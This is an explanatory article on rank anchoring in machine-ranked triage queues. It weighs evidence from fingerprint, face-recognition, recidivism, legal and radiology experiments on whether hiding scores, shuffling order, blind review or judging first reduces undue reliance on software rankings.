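# Score hiding, order randomization and blind review as defenses against rank anchoring

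## What is rank anchoring, and what can an interface hide?

Rank anchoring is the tendency to give an item's place in a machine-sorted list, or the score behind that place, more weight than it warrants when judging the item. It can arise wherever people work through a triage queue, a list of items awaiting human review that usually puts those a machine rates most important first. Security teams, hospitals, law firms and police forces use such queues because they receive more material than their staff can read.

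The Federal Bureau of Investigation runs a ranked queue for tips from the public. Software scores the text of each tip, and people review the highest-scored tips first, according to an undated AI inventory from the Department of Justice. Social media posts go forward for review only if they score above a set threshold, according to the department's 2023 inventory. In May 2026 the bureau's director, Kash Patel, wrote that every tip now receives a "lead value", according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). In Britain, a group of universities and the Alan Turing Institute plan to build AI that recommends which intelligence data people should review first, according to Professional Security's *AI for intelligence analysis*. Very few published studies observe intelligence analysts working through such a queue, and most of the evidence comes from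 fingerprint and face matching, medical images, legal document review and security alerts.

In an invented example, a queue holds 1,000 reports, 20 of which are relevant, meaning they deserve follow-up. The analysts have time to open 200.

| Ranks | Reports | Relevant reports | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 101–180 | 80 | 3 | 3.75% |
| 181–200 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 201–1,000 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

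Within each band, the relevant reports are evenly spaced. Analysts who open 200 reports by working down the list see 16 of the 20 relevant ones. If they picked 200 at random, they would see 4 on average. Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are relevant, is therefore 8% for analysts who follow the ranking and averages 2% for those who ignore it.

Each row on the analyst's screen shows a rank, a score from 0 to 100, a title, a source and an arrival time. Commercial queues look much like this. Microsoft's Defender Queue Assistant sorts security incidents, which are bundles of related alerts, and shows each incident's score next to the factors that contributed most to it (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026, *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*).

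### Opening and judging

A ranking influences whether an analyst opens an item, and it influences what the analyst concludes after opening it. Researchers who study search engines model the two separately. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, set out a formula for clicks on search results. In terms of a triage queue it reads:

chance that the analyst marks an item as relevant = o × [h × r + f × (1 − r)]

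Here o is the chance that the analyst opens an item at that rank, and r is the chance that the item is relevant. The analyst marks an opened item as relevant with chance h if it is relevant and f if it is not. All but r depend on where the item appears in the list.

Suppose the analysts open only the top 200 reports, which include 16 of the 20 relevant ones. Suppose they also recognize 15 of those 16 but dismiss the one ranked between 181 and 200 because its score is low. They miss five relevant reports, four because they never opened them and one because they misjudged it. An interface change that improves only judging can therefore recover at most one report.

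An item's position affects whether people open it, even when the position carries no information. Users of the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef received ten million article recommendations, some of them in shuffled order. The top position drew 53% more clicks in Sowiport, and 87% more in JabRef, than it would have without any effect of position, according to *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018). Those readers could stop wherever they liked. For an analyst with a quota of 200, the gradual loss of attention down the list matters less than the cutoff, beyond which the chance of opening an item is zero. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the first effect position bias and the second item-selection bias, and reserves "trust bias" for the effect of rank on judging.

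The FBI uses a cutoff of this kind for social media posts. Officials say a human assesses every tip. But in a September 2019 email quoted in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*, a bureau IT specialist pointed to two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and told colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything.

Bias in which items users open and bias in how they judge them also need separate corrections. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that reweighting clicks by the chance that a user looked at the item cannot remove trust bias, because unopened items lose clicks while misplaced trust adds them. This matters for any queue that learns from its users. The FBI's model learned from reviewers' past decisions, and a model retrained on decisions that people made while seeing its ranking would learn partly from its own output. In intelligence work, analysts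 also help decide what to collect next, so a ranking that influences what they read can also influence collection, as *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) argues.

### When is following the machine a bias?

The word "anchoring" comes from experiments with irrelevant numbers. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25 on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, so any influence it had on the answers was an error.

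Automation bias, a related idea, is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, without adequate checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person adopts wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In the invented queue, an analyst who forwards an irrelevant report from rank 5 makes a commission error, and one who dismisses a relevant report from rank 190 makes an omission error.

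Unlike the wheel, a machine's rank carries information. Suppose an analyst finds a detail that turns up ten times as often in relevant reports as in irrelevant ones. By Bayes' rule, the detail multiplies the odds of relevance by ten. For a report in the top 100, the odds rise from 12:88 to 120:88, a probability of 58%. For a report below rank 200, they rise from 4:796 to 40:796, or about 5%. An analyst who finds the detail in both reports therefore reasons correctly in following up the first and dropping the second. This calculation assumes that the score does not already reflect the detail. If it does, the analyst counts the detail twice, and rank influences the judgment too much.

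Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, raises this objection to a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues. In that study, crowd workers used a model to help predict whether students would pass a class. They were told that the model was 85% accurate, but in the second experiment it was right about 60% of the time. Workers without the model did better on the cases it got wrong, which the researchers took as harm from anchoring, but workers with the model did better on the cases it got right. Collins notes that, across the conditions, whatever made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins had to read this off published charts because the raw data are not public, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. People who rely on a model they have good reason to think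 accurate are using information, even when that information turns out to be bad.

Collins also argues that people usually anchor too little, since most statistical models beat unaided humans and human adjustments often make the results worse. This argument is weaker for a triage queue, where the analyst may know things the score leaves out, such as a source's history or a colleague's current case.

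Agreement with the machine's ranking is therefore weak evidence of anchoring. Microsoft's experts, who could not see the system's scores, chose the most urgent incidents in the queues of 1,000 customer organizations. The system's top ten matched theirs 92.8% of the time, against 9.5% for a random ten, so it is sensible to follow its ranking. In a separate sample of 354,403 sessions, users kept the default order in 97.4% of them, but they could have done so because they had judged the ranking sound or because they had never thought about it. Freitas and colleagues warn that their figures on which incidents analysts inspect reflect both an incident's merit and its position on the screen.

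A cleaner test is to give the same item different ranks at random and compare the verdicts, so that any difference comes from the rank. This measures how much rank affects people's verdicts, but it doesn't show that they are irrational, since they may have good reason to think the order meaningful. The distinction matters less to the organization, which misses a relevant report even when the person had a reasonable motive for dismissing it.

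### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the screen labels every report in the top 100 "relevant", and the label is right for 12 reports and wrong for 88. One analyst accepts 11 of the right labels and 22 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance is 22 out of 88, or 25%, and under-reliance is 1 out of 12, or about 8%. A colleague accepts 5 right labels and 28 wrong ones, so the colleague's over-reliance is 32% and under-reliance 58%. Both agreed with the machine 33 times, so a manager who tracked only agreement would see no difference between them.

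These fractions don't show whether the machine caused the error, because an analyst who accepts a wrong label might have made the same mistake alone. To tell, researchers need to record the analyst's judgment before showing the machine's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 did this. They also found that 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so their rates are a poor guide to trained analysts. Some studies divide by all wrong advice, as above, and others only by the cases where person and machine at first disagreed, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

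Weight of advice suits judgments on a scale. The formula, as Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give it, is:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst puts the chance that a report matters at 20%, sees a machine score of 80 and settles on 50%, the analyst has moved 30 of the 60 points toward the score. The weight of advice is therefore 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the analyst ignored the score, and 1 means the analyst adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the score, because the divisor is then zero.

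A high weight on advice can be rational and need not indicate anchoring. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually beats either one, so Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of about 0.5 as rational in that case. Pooling 129 datasets, they found that people moved only 32% of the way toward advice described as low in quality and 48% toward advice described as high in quality. The best weight also depends on who is more accurate. For unbiased, independent estimates, it equals the variance of the analyst's errors divided by the sum of the analyst's and the machine's error variances. If the machine's error variance is a third of the analyst's, the best weight on the machine's estimate is 0.75.

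In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. The researchers call this anchoring, though it is close to what the averaging benchmark recommends, and the AI improved accuracy overall. In about 7% of cases, an expert gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one from the AI. This is stronger evidence of a problem, but it has to be weighed against the wrong assessments that the AI helped experts correct.

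### Four defenses

Score hiding keeps the machine's score off the screen, either permanently or until the analyst has recorded a judgment. In delayed disclosure, a variant of score hiding, the score appears after the first judgment and the analyst may then revise that judgment. Score hiding affects how analysts judge reports, but if the queue stays sorted by score, they still open the same 200.

Hiding the score in a sorted queue still leaves the rank visible. An analyst who opens the fourth of 1,000 reports knows that the machine rated it above 996 others, even without seeing its score. Position can also reveal more than the score does. Microsoft caps the displayed score at 100 but sorts incidents by raw scores that can be higher, so when several incidents show 100, only their position distinguishes them. In some experiments, position has influenced people more than the score did.

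Order randomization presents items in random order, so an item's position is unrelated to its score. It protects judgments from anchoring only if the score is hidden too. Its effect on which items analysts open depends on how much of the list the designer shuffles. If analysts open 200 reports from a shuffle of all 1,000, they reach 4 relevant ones on average, as they would without a ranking. If the designer shuffles only the top 200, analysts who open all 200 still reach all 16 relevant reports among them.

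Interleaving mixes reports that the machine ranked low, or did not rank, into the queue without marking them. It is the only defense aimed mainly at which reports analysts open, since it gives those below rank 200 some chance of being read. It also affects how analysts judge the reports, because a place in the queue no longer guarantees a high score. Unless analysts get more time, each inserted report displaces one that the machine ranked higher.

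Blind review gives an item to someone who does not know the machine's output or an earlier reviewer's conclusion. When used as a second check, it affects how reports are judged but cannot recover a report that nobody opened. Hiding the earlier reviewer's conclusion and hiding the machine's score are separate safeguards, because a second reviewer who sees the same score may repeat the first reviewer's mistake for the same reason.

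Designers can combine these measures. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), four analysts at a security operations center reviewed alerts with all model scores removed. The researchers assigned the decks of alerts at random and did not tell the analysts that a model was involved. Three analysts who reviewed the same deck escalated 62.2%, 17.2% and 24.2% of the alerts, so large differences between analysts remained even with the model hidden.

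### What counts as success

A defense succeeds if the machine errors it helps analysts catch outnumber the correct machine advice they newly reject and the relevant items they no longer reach. Suppose that hiding the scores leads analysts to recognize two relevant reports between ranks 101 and 180 that they would otherwise have dismissed. They also dismiss one relevant report in the top 100 that they would have passed on if they had seen the scores. Because they work more slowly, they reach rank 180 instead of 200 and miss the one relevant report in between. They have gained two reports and lost two, so the defense fails, even though they judge the reports they read more independently. The same tally can include false alarms, with each one that analysts newly reject counted as a machine error caught. An agency that considers a missed report far worse than a wasted hour would give missed reports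 more weight than false alarms.

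## Do rank and score sway trained experts?

Researchers have tested the effect of rank on trained experts most directly with fingerprint examiners, who work with machine-ranked lists every day. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a crime-scene print with a database that may hold millions of prints, then returns a candidate list of the most similar ones, ranked by similarity. An examiner usually compares the top 10 to 20 candidates by eye, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023). The examiner judges each candidate to be an identification (the two prints come from the same finger), an exclusion (they don't) or inconclusive.

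Examiners have some reason to trust the ranking. A review of fingerprint evidence by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) cited a 2010 government test of the search software. The best system put the true match first in 66.7% of 1,114 searches through 100,000 prints, and results improved when the test was repeated with updated software. Still, an examiner who looked only at the best system's top candidate in the 2010 test would have missed the match in a third of searches.

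### Moving the true match

In an experiment reported in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) gave 23 examiners 3,680 candidate lists, 160 each, as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, for 55,200 comparisons in all. When a list contained the true match, the researchers placed it at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom.

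Position had an especially clear effect on comparison time. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top, according to the summary of the experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025). *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reported that position also affected how often examiners wrongly excluded the true match and how often they wrongly called it inconclusive.

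Shorter looks could explain some of those misses. Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, tracked the eye movements of 121 examiners during 1,444 difficult comparisons. Examiners who missed an identification that the consensus of other examiners supported tended to have spent less time on the comparison and looked at fewer regions of the prints. This correlation doesn't show that shorter looks cause misses, because an examiner may also cut a comparison short when the print is poor.

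Examiners also made more false identifications at the top of the list, some of them when the true match was further down. These mistakes are more serious for a suspect than missed matches, but they are weaker evidence of anchoring. The software puts the most similar wrong prints near the top, so if the researchers left those prints in place, examiners would have mistaken them for the true match more often even while ignoring rank. The missed matches are stronger evidence because the researchers chose the true match's position.

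The scores of the matching prints, however, did not affect the examiners. One possible reason is that a raw matching score is harder to interpret than a rank. Manufacturers keep their methods secret, and AAAS notes that outside scientists therefore struggle to say how much a search result proves. The researchers designed the experiment around position, though, so their finding that scores had no effect is less secure than their finding about position. Gibb and Riemen, one of whom manages the Dutch police's fingerprint search system, write that both position and score can influence examiners.

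It is also unclear how often the position effect causes mistakes in ordinary work. A quality-control team at one laboratory gave examiners test prints without identifying them as tests. The examiners made no false identifications and missed the right candidate only twice when the search had returned it, according to CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics. These results are reassuring about the examiners but compatible with a strong position effect, because the software may have ranked most of the true matches near the top, where examiners look hardest.

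### Is it wrong to favor the top?

Examiners who concentrate on the top of the list may simply have learned where the matches are. Gibb and Riemen warn that if 95% of matches appear at rank 1, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. If every list of 15 contains the match, and the other 5% of matches are spread evenly over the 14 lower ranks, a match is 266 times as likely to be at rank 1 as at rank 9. If 66.7% of matches are at rank 1, as in the 2010 test, it is 28 times as likely.

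More accurate software therefore gives examiners a better reason to skim the lower candidates, and they miss fewer matches when they do. In 1,000 such searches, an examiner who checked only the top candidate would miss 333 matches at the older accuracy and 50 at the newer one. Those 50 would be hard to notice, however, because an examiner who rarely sees a match at rank 9 has little reason to suspect one there.

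Dror and Wertheim deliberately placed true matches at the bottom of lists, where the software seldom puts them. Their experiment therefore measures how much the examiners' habit hurts their performance when the software is wrong, but not whether they would do better overall if they gave every candidate equal time.

The habit is harder to defend in the invented queue, where a report in the top 100 is only about three times as likely to matter as one between ranks 101 and 180. Analysts who skimmed the second hundred reports could miss four relevant ones. A fingerprint search also has only one right answer, so an examiner can reasonably stop after finding the match, whereas an analyst who finds a relevant report at rank 5 has learned nothing about the one at rank 150.

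### What a score does on its own

The score plays a larger role in experiments with lay people, though some of them don't separate its effect from that of position. Stewart and Kukucka recruited 149 people online to act as facial examiners. Each participant compared a surveillance image of an armed robber with three similar-looking faces of presumably innocent people, which a recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, and told participants that a higher score meant a closer resemblance according to the program.

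Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7. On average they gave 4.21 to whichever face had the score of 98, 3.58 to the one with 90 and 3.20 to the one with 84. Their decisions about which face, if any, was the robber's didn't follow the same pattern. Of the 110 participants who picked a face, 34.5% chose the one with 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84. With only 110 choices, each share has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on decisions.

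The face with the 98 always came first, the 90 second and the 84 third, so participants may have been responding to the order as well as the number, and the ratings can't separate the two effects. Each participant also saw only one set of scores and had no chance to learn how reliable the program was. Many paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a check of six true-or-false statements about what they had seen. Stewart and Kukucka kept the rest in the analysis and argue that this probably made the measured effects smaller.

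In a parallel task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. Of the 84 participants who picked a face, 51.2% chose the man said to have a record of similar crimes, 26.2% chose the man said to have been in prison at the time, and 22.6% chose the man said to be a military veteran. Biography seems to have influenced decisions more than scores did, but the comparison is confounded because the researchers used White faces for the scores and Black faces for the biographies, and most participants were White. The result is still relevant to a triage screen that shows each report's title and source, because hiding the score doesn't remove an analyst's opinion of the source.

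A 2019 online experiment tested the effect of scores shown without a ranked list. Crowd workers read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida and rated how likely each was to reoffend. Each profile included a risk score from COMPAS, a program that many US state courts use to predict reoffending. The researchers lowered every score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. Workers who saw the low scores gave an average rating of 3.88, and those who saw the high scores gave 5.96. The two versions of a score differed by at most six points, so the gap between the groups' average ratings was at least a third of the gap between the scores they saw.

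In that experiment only the number varied, so a score can sway people even without a rank. The workers also had some reason to use the score. In a companion experiment with 225 workers, COMPAS predicted correctly for 65.0% of the defendants, while workers who didn't see its scores did so for 54.2%. Showing workers the true scores didn't improve their accuracy, which was 51.0%, a difference from the 54.2% small enough to be chance. A written warning that the scores might be unfair to minority defendants made no significant difference to accuracy either.

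### How a label changes a judgment

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, examined why a machine's verdict changes a person's. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge whether 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person, on a seven-point scale of certainty. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label on each pair, which the researchers said came from a computer or, for some volunteers, from a human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labeled "same person" and half saw it labeled "different people", so the labels carried no information. The researchers dropped 33 volunteers who misjudged easy pairs of celebrity photographs.

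A label could make people worse at telling faces apart, perhaps by distracting them. Or it could change how much resemblance they want to see before they say "same". Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, measures these separately. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people correctly call "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call "same". Let z convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

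discrimination (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

threshold (c) = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, and a higher c means that they need more resemblance before they say "same".

| Label on the pair | Correct "same" (H) | Wrong "same" (F) | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
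| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed how readily volunteers answered "same person", but differences in how well they told matching from non-matching pairs were within the margin of error. Compared with no label, a "same person" label led volunteers to correctly accept two more matching pairs in every hundred and wrongly accept six more non-matching ones. Answers on the seven-point scale averaged 0.39 points higher with a "same person" label than with a "different people" label. Labels attributed to a human had practically the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a person, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. People's stated trust in a source is therefore a poor guide to how much it will influence them.

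A shift of this size would do little damage in the invented queue. If a place in the top 100 affected analysts as the "same person" label affected the volunteers, and a place in the second 100 affected them as "different people" did, they would recognize 72% of the 12 relevant reports in the top 100 and 66% of the 4 in the second 100. That is 11.3 in all, compared with 11.2 (70% of the 16) without any influence from rank. The influence would also add about three false alarms. Even if the top 100 held only 4 relevant reports and the second 100 held 12, it would reduce the number recognized by less than half a report.

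This calculation assumes that rank changes only the threshold. The volunteers all looked at the same 12 pairs, with unlimited time for each. The fingerprint examiners spent less time on candidates lower in the list, and people who look less carefully are likely to discriminate less well, whatever their threshold. Position could therefore do harm that a score or a label does not. This is a conjecture, because no experiment described here measured both effects in the same people, but it would explain why examiners responded to position and not to scores.

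### Do experts differ from lay participants?

Some evidence suggests that experts are no less easily swayed than lay people. In a 1987 experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, real estate agents and business students valued the same house after reading a brochure with either a high or a low asking price. The agents' valuations differed by 41% of the gap between the two prices, and the students' by 48%. Stewart and Kukucka found only one study that directly compared forensic experts with novices, and in that study biasing information affected experienced crime-scene investigators as much as it did undergraduates. They also cite an older experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

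Trained experts may respond differently from lay participants. Professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which gives them some protection against false identifications. They also use the software for years, whereas the lay participants saw it for minutes. But experience improves judgment only when people find out whether they were right, and an intelligence analyst who dismisses a report may never learn that it mattered. Not all real users are trained experts, either. Only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, according to a report that Stewart and Kukucka cite.

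The evidence that position sways trained experts more than scores do comes mainly from one experiment with 23 people. That is a small sample if individuals can differ as widely as the security analysts did over identical alerts. OSAC (2025), which coordinates forensic standards in the United States, still listed the effect of contextual information on fingerprint examiners as a research need in March 2025. Fingerprint comparison is also a narrower task than judging a report. An examiner looks for agreement between two images, while an analyst weighs a source's history, the plausibility of a claim and what else is known. Analysts therefore have more room to disagree, and rank may influence them more.

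### What hiding the score leaves in place

If the fingerprint result holds for analysts, deleting the score column but keeping the queue sorted removes the weaker cue and leaves the stronger one. Showing reports one at a time in score order would hide the list, but analysts could still notice that relevant reports become rarer as the day goes on. Shuffling the queue but leaving the scores on the screen is also a mistake, because the recidivism experiment shows that a number can influence people without a ranking.

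Stewart and Kukucka recommend that face recognition systems both hide the scores and randomize the order. The Dutch police still show examiners the score but are considering the same two changes for fingerprints. Gibb and Riemen say the idea needs more research first. None of the experiments above compared sorted and shuffled lists, each with and without scores, which is the comparison needed to show how much each change contributes.

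A simpler alternative is to leave the screen unchanged and warn people about rank. AAAS gives a strong reason to doubt that this would work: people have little insight into what has influenced them. It cites the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who argued that people can correct for an unwanted influence only if they notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control to make the correction. A warned analyst may meet the first two conditions. The third is much harder, because the right correction for rank 150 depends on how good the ranking is, which analysts seldom know.

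Hiding the machine's output can also remove information that experts need. An expert group that AAAS quotes classed the fact that a print came from a database search as both potentially biasing and relevant to the examiner's task. It is relevant because a search through millions of prints will turn up some very similar prints from other people, and more of them as the database grows. An examiner who knows this should ask for closer agreement before declaring a match. Analysts likewise need to know whether a score already reflects a detail, so that they don't count it twice. A screen that hides every score and shuffles every report should therefore still explain what the software looks for.

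## Does judging first and seeing the score later help?

In delayed disclosure, the analyst reads a report without seeing its score or rank and records a judgment, such as a 60% chance that the report matters. The system then shows the machine's score, say 20, and the analyst either keeps the first judgment or revises it. The system stores both answers, so the agency can calculate the weight of advice. The design also needs a shuffled queue, because a sorted one would reveal the rank.

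Judging first could help an agency in two ways. The final judgment may be better because the analyst has thought about the report before seeing the score. Even if it isn't, the agency has a record of what the analyst thought without the machine. The evidence is much stronger for the second benefit.

### The Mayfield error

An error by the FBI did much to promote a version of delayed disclosure in forensic laboratories. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. The FBI's search software returned a list of 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners concluded that the print was his, and an independent examiner appointed by the court agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to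 an Algerian man.

The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and found that the examiners had reasoned backward from Mayfield's print, which really was very similar to the one from Madrid. Because they expected the two to match, they began to see details from Mayfield's print in the blurred Madrid print that were not there. The FBI then adopted a linear approach, in which examiners must analyze the crime-scene print and document its features before they look at any candidate's print. They can amend their notes later but must record the change.

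In 2015 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues described a general form of this procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyzes the crime scene evidence and records the findings before seeing the suspect's sample. After that, the examiner can revise the first analysis only within set limits.

The procedure differs from delayed disclosure of a score because a fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the candidate's print to compare it with the latent print, while an analyst can judge a report without ever seeing its score. The Mayfield error is also weak evidence about rank anchoring, since his print was fourth on the list and the examiners passed over three higher candidates to reach it. It shows that people can see more in an ambiguous item once they know what they are supposed to find. A high score could have the same effect on an analyst reading a vague report,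 but unlike the candidate's print, it gives no specific details to look for.

### Better first judgments, similar final ones

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants in three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed toward either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

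One group of 76 saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict with the rating off the screen. The other 74 gave their own verdict first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Everyone could answer high, medium or low.

In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the verdict that the witnesses supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. Because the rating was wrong and only the second group had seen it, this gap mainly shows that wrong ratings do harm. When the judge-first group saw the rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% for the other group at the matching step, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. Another 32 settled on "medium", so the wrong rating mostly made people less sure of a correct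 answer.

People who judged first were also less accurate when the AI was right. In the first two cases, 63.2% of those who had seen the rating gave two correct verdicts, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it.

In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, three of them with wrong AI ratings, and rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average of 18, and those who had already seen the AI's rating gave 28. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. This time the two groups did about equally well when the AI was right. But judging first still did not protect the verdicts people gave with the wrong ratings on the screen, where 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the other group got all three cases right.

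Agudo and colleagues recommend that people judge first, use the AI as a second opinion, and have a third party settle any disagreement. Their results support using a third party more than judging first. The judge-first group gave its best answers before seeing the AI's, and an organization that looks only at the final verdict loses those answers.

Earlier experiments with lay people also had mixed results. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people predicted defendants' behavior before trial most accurately when they made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's, although the gain was small. A similar experiment in 2021 found no difference between predicting first and seeing the algorithm's prediction first. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), a large online group tried to spot deepfakes, which are videos or images faked with AI. Advice from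 an AI improved their performance equally whether it appeared at once or after a first evaluation. Fitting a model to their choices suggested that trust mattered instead, and that people adjusted it as the AI did better or worse than they expected.

### Physicians and radiologists

The best result for delayed disclosure comes from a study of physicians. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some saw the AI's advice along with the clinical information, some saw it after making a first diagnosis, and some never saw it. Those who saw it after a first diagnosis were the most accurate, and those who never saw it were the least accurate. The recordings suggest this was because physicians who diagnosed first worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were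 also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Thinking aloud may itself have made the physicians more deliberate, though, so analysts who work silently through 200 reports might engage less with the AI's reasons.

A randomized trial with 70 American physicians gives slight evidence against judging first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built on GPT-4 that compared its own analysis of a case with the physician's and commented on the differences. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, while those who judged first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The three-point difference between the final scores could be chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points.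 On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which is unlikely to be chance.

However, the assistant's second opinion was not fully independent, because physicians in the judge-first group typed in their own answers before it gave its analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the assistant's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the assistant did. This may have put the judge-first group at a disadvantage, since a second opinion that repeats the first is less useful. A chatbot that reads the analyst's notes before commenting would have the same problem, but a triage score would not if the software calculates it before the analyst opens the report.

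Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists, whose work is closer to a queue of many quick judgments. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional findings, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their findings.

Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw the AI's answers from the start and on 89% when they saw them later. Most findings were absent, so high agreement was easy to reach. When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists reported the finding 71% of the time if they had seen the flag from the start and 65% of the time if they saw it later.

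The screen flagged a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. X-rays that score 59% and 60% should look much alike, so a sudden jump in reported findings at 60% suggests that the flag itself influences people's answers. The jump was 24 percentage points when the flag was visible from the start and 11 points when it appeared later. The delayed group rarely changed an answer after seeing the flags, so something else probably caused much of its 11-point jump. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer estimate of the early flags' effect than the full 24 points.

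Seeing the flag at once mainly increased reporting of findings that were not critical to the animal's health. The radiologists reported 76% of these flagged findings when they saw the flag at once and 65% when they saw it later. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

Early flags hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 91% with the AI visible from the start and 90% with a delay. The AI alone reached 94%. The balance was different when the AI was wrong. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, where the correct answer is most certain, the results were:

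| | AI visible from the start | AI shown after a first judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging before seeing the AI's output lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. These differences are about the size of the margins of error, and the experiment, with only 19 radiologists, was too small to measure them well.

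The radiologists who judged first spent about as long on each image as those who saw the AI's output at once, an average of 191 seconds against 189. But they found the AI useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were more likely to say that it slowed them down. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they would have asked a colleague 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group. Judging first seems to have made the radiologists more confident, which protects against a wrong score but also makes a correct one easier to dismiss.

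### Advice on request, or only on disagreement

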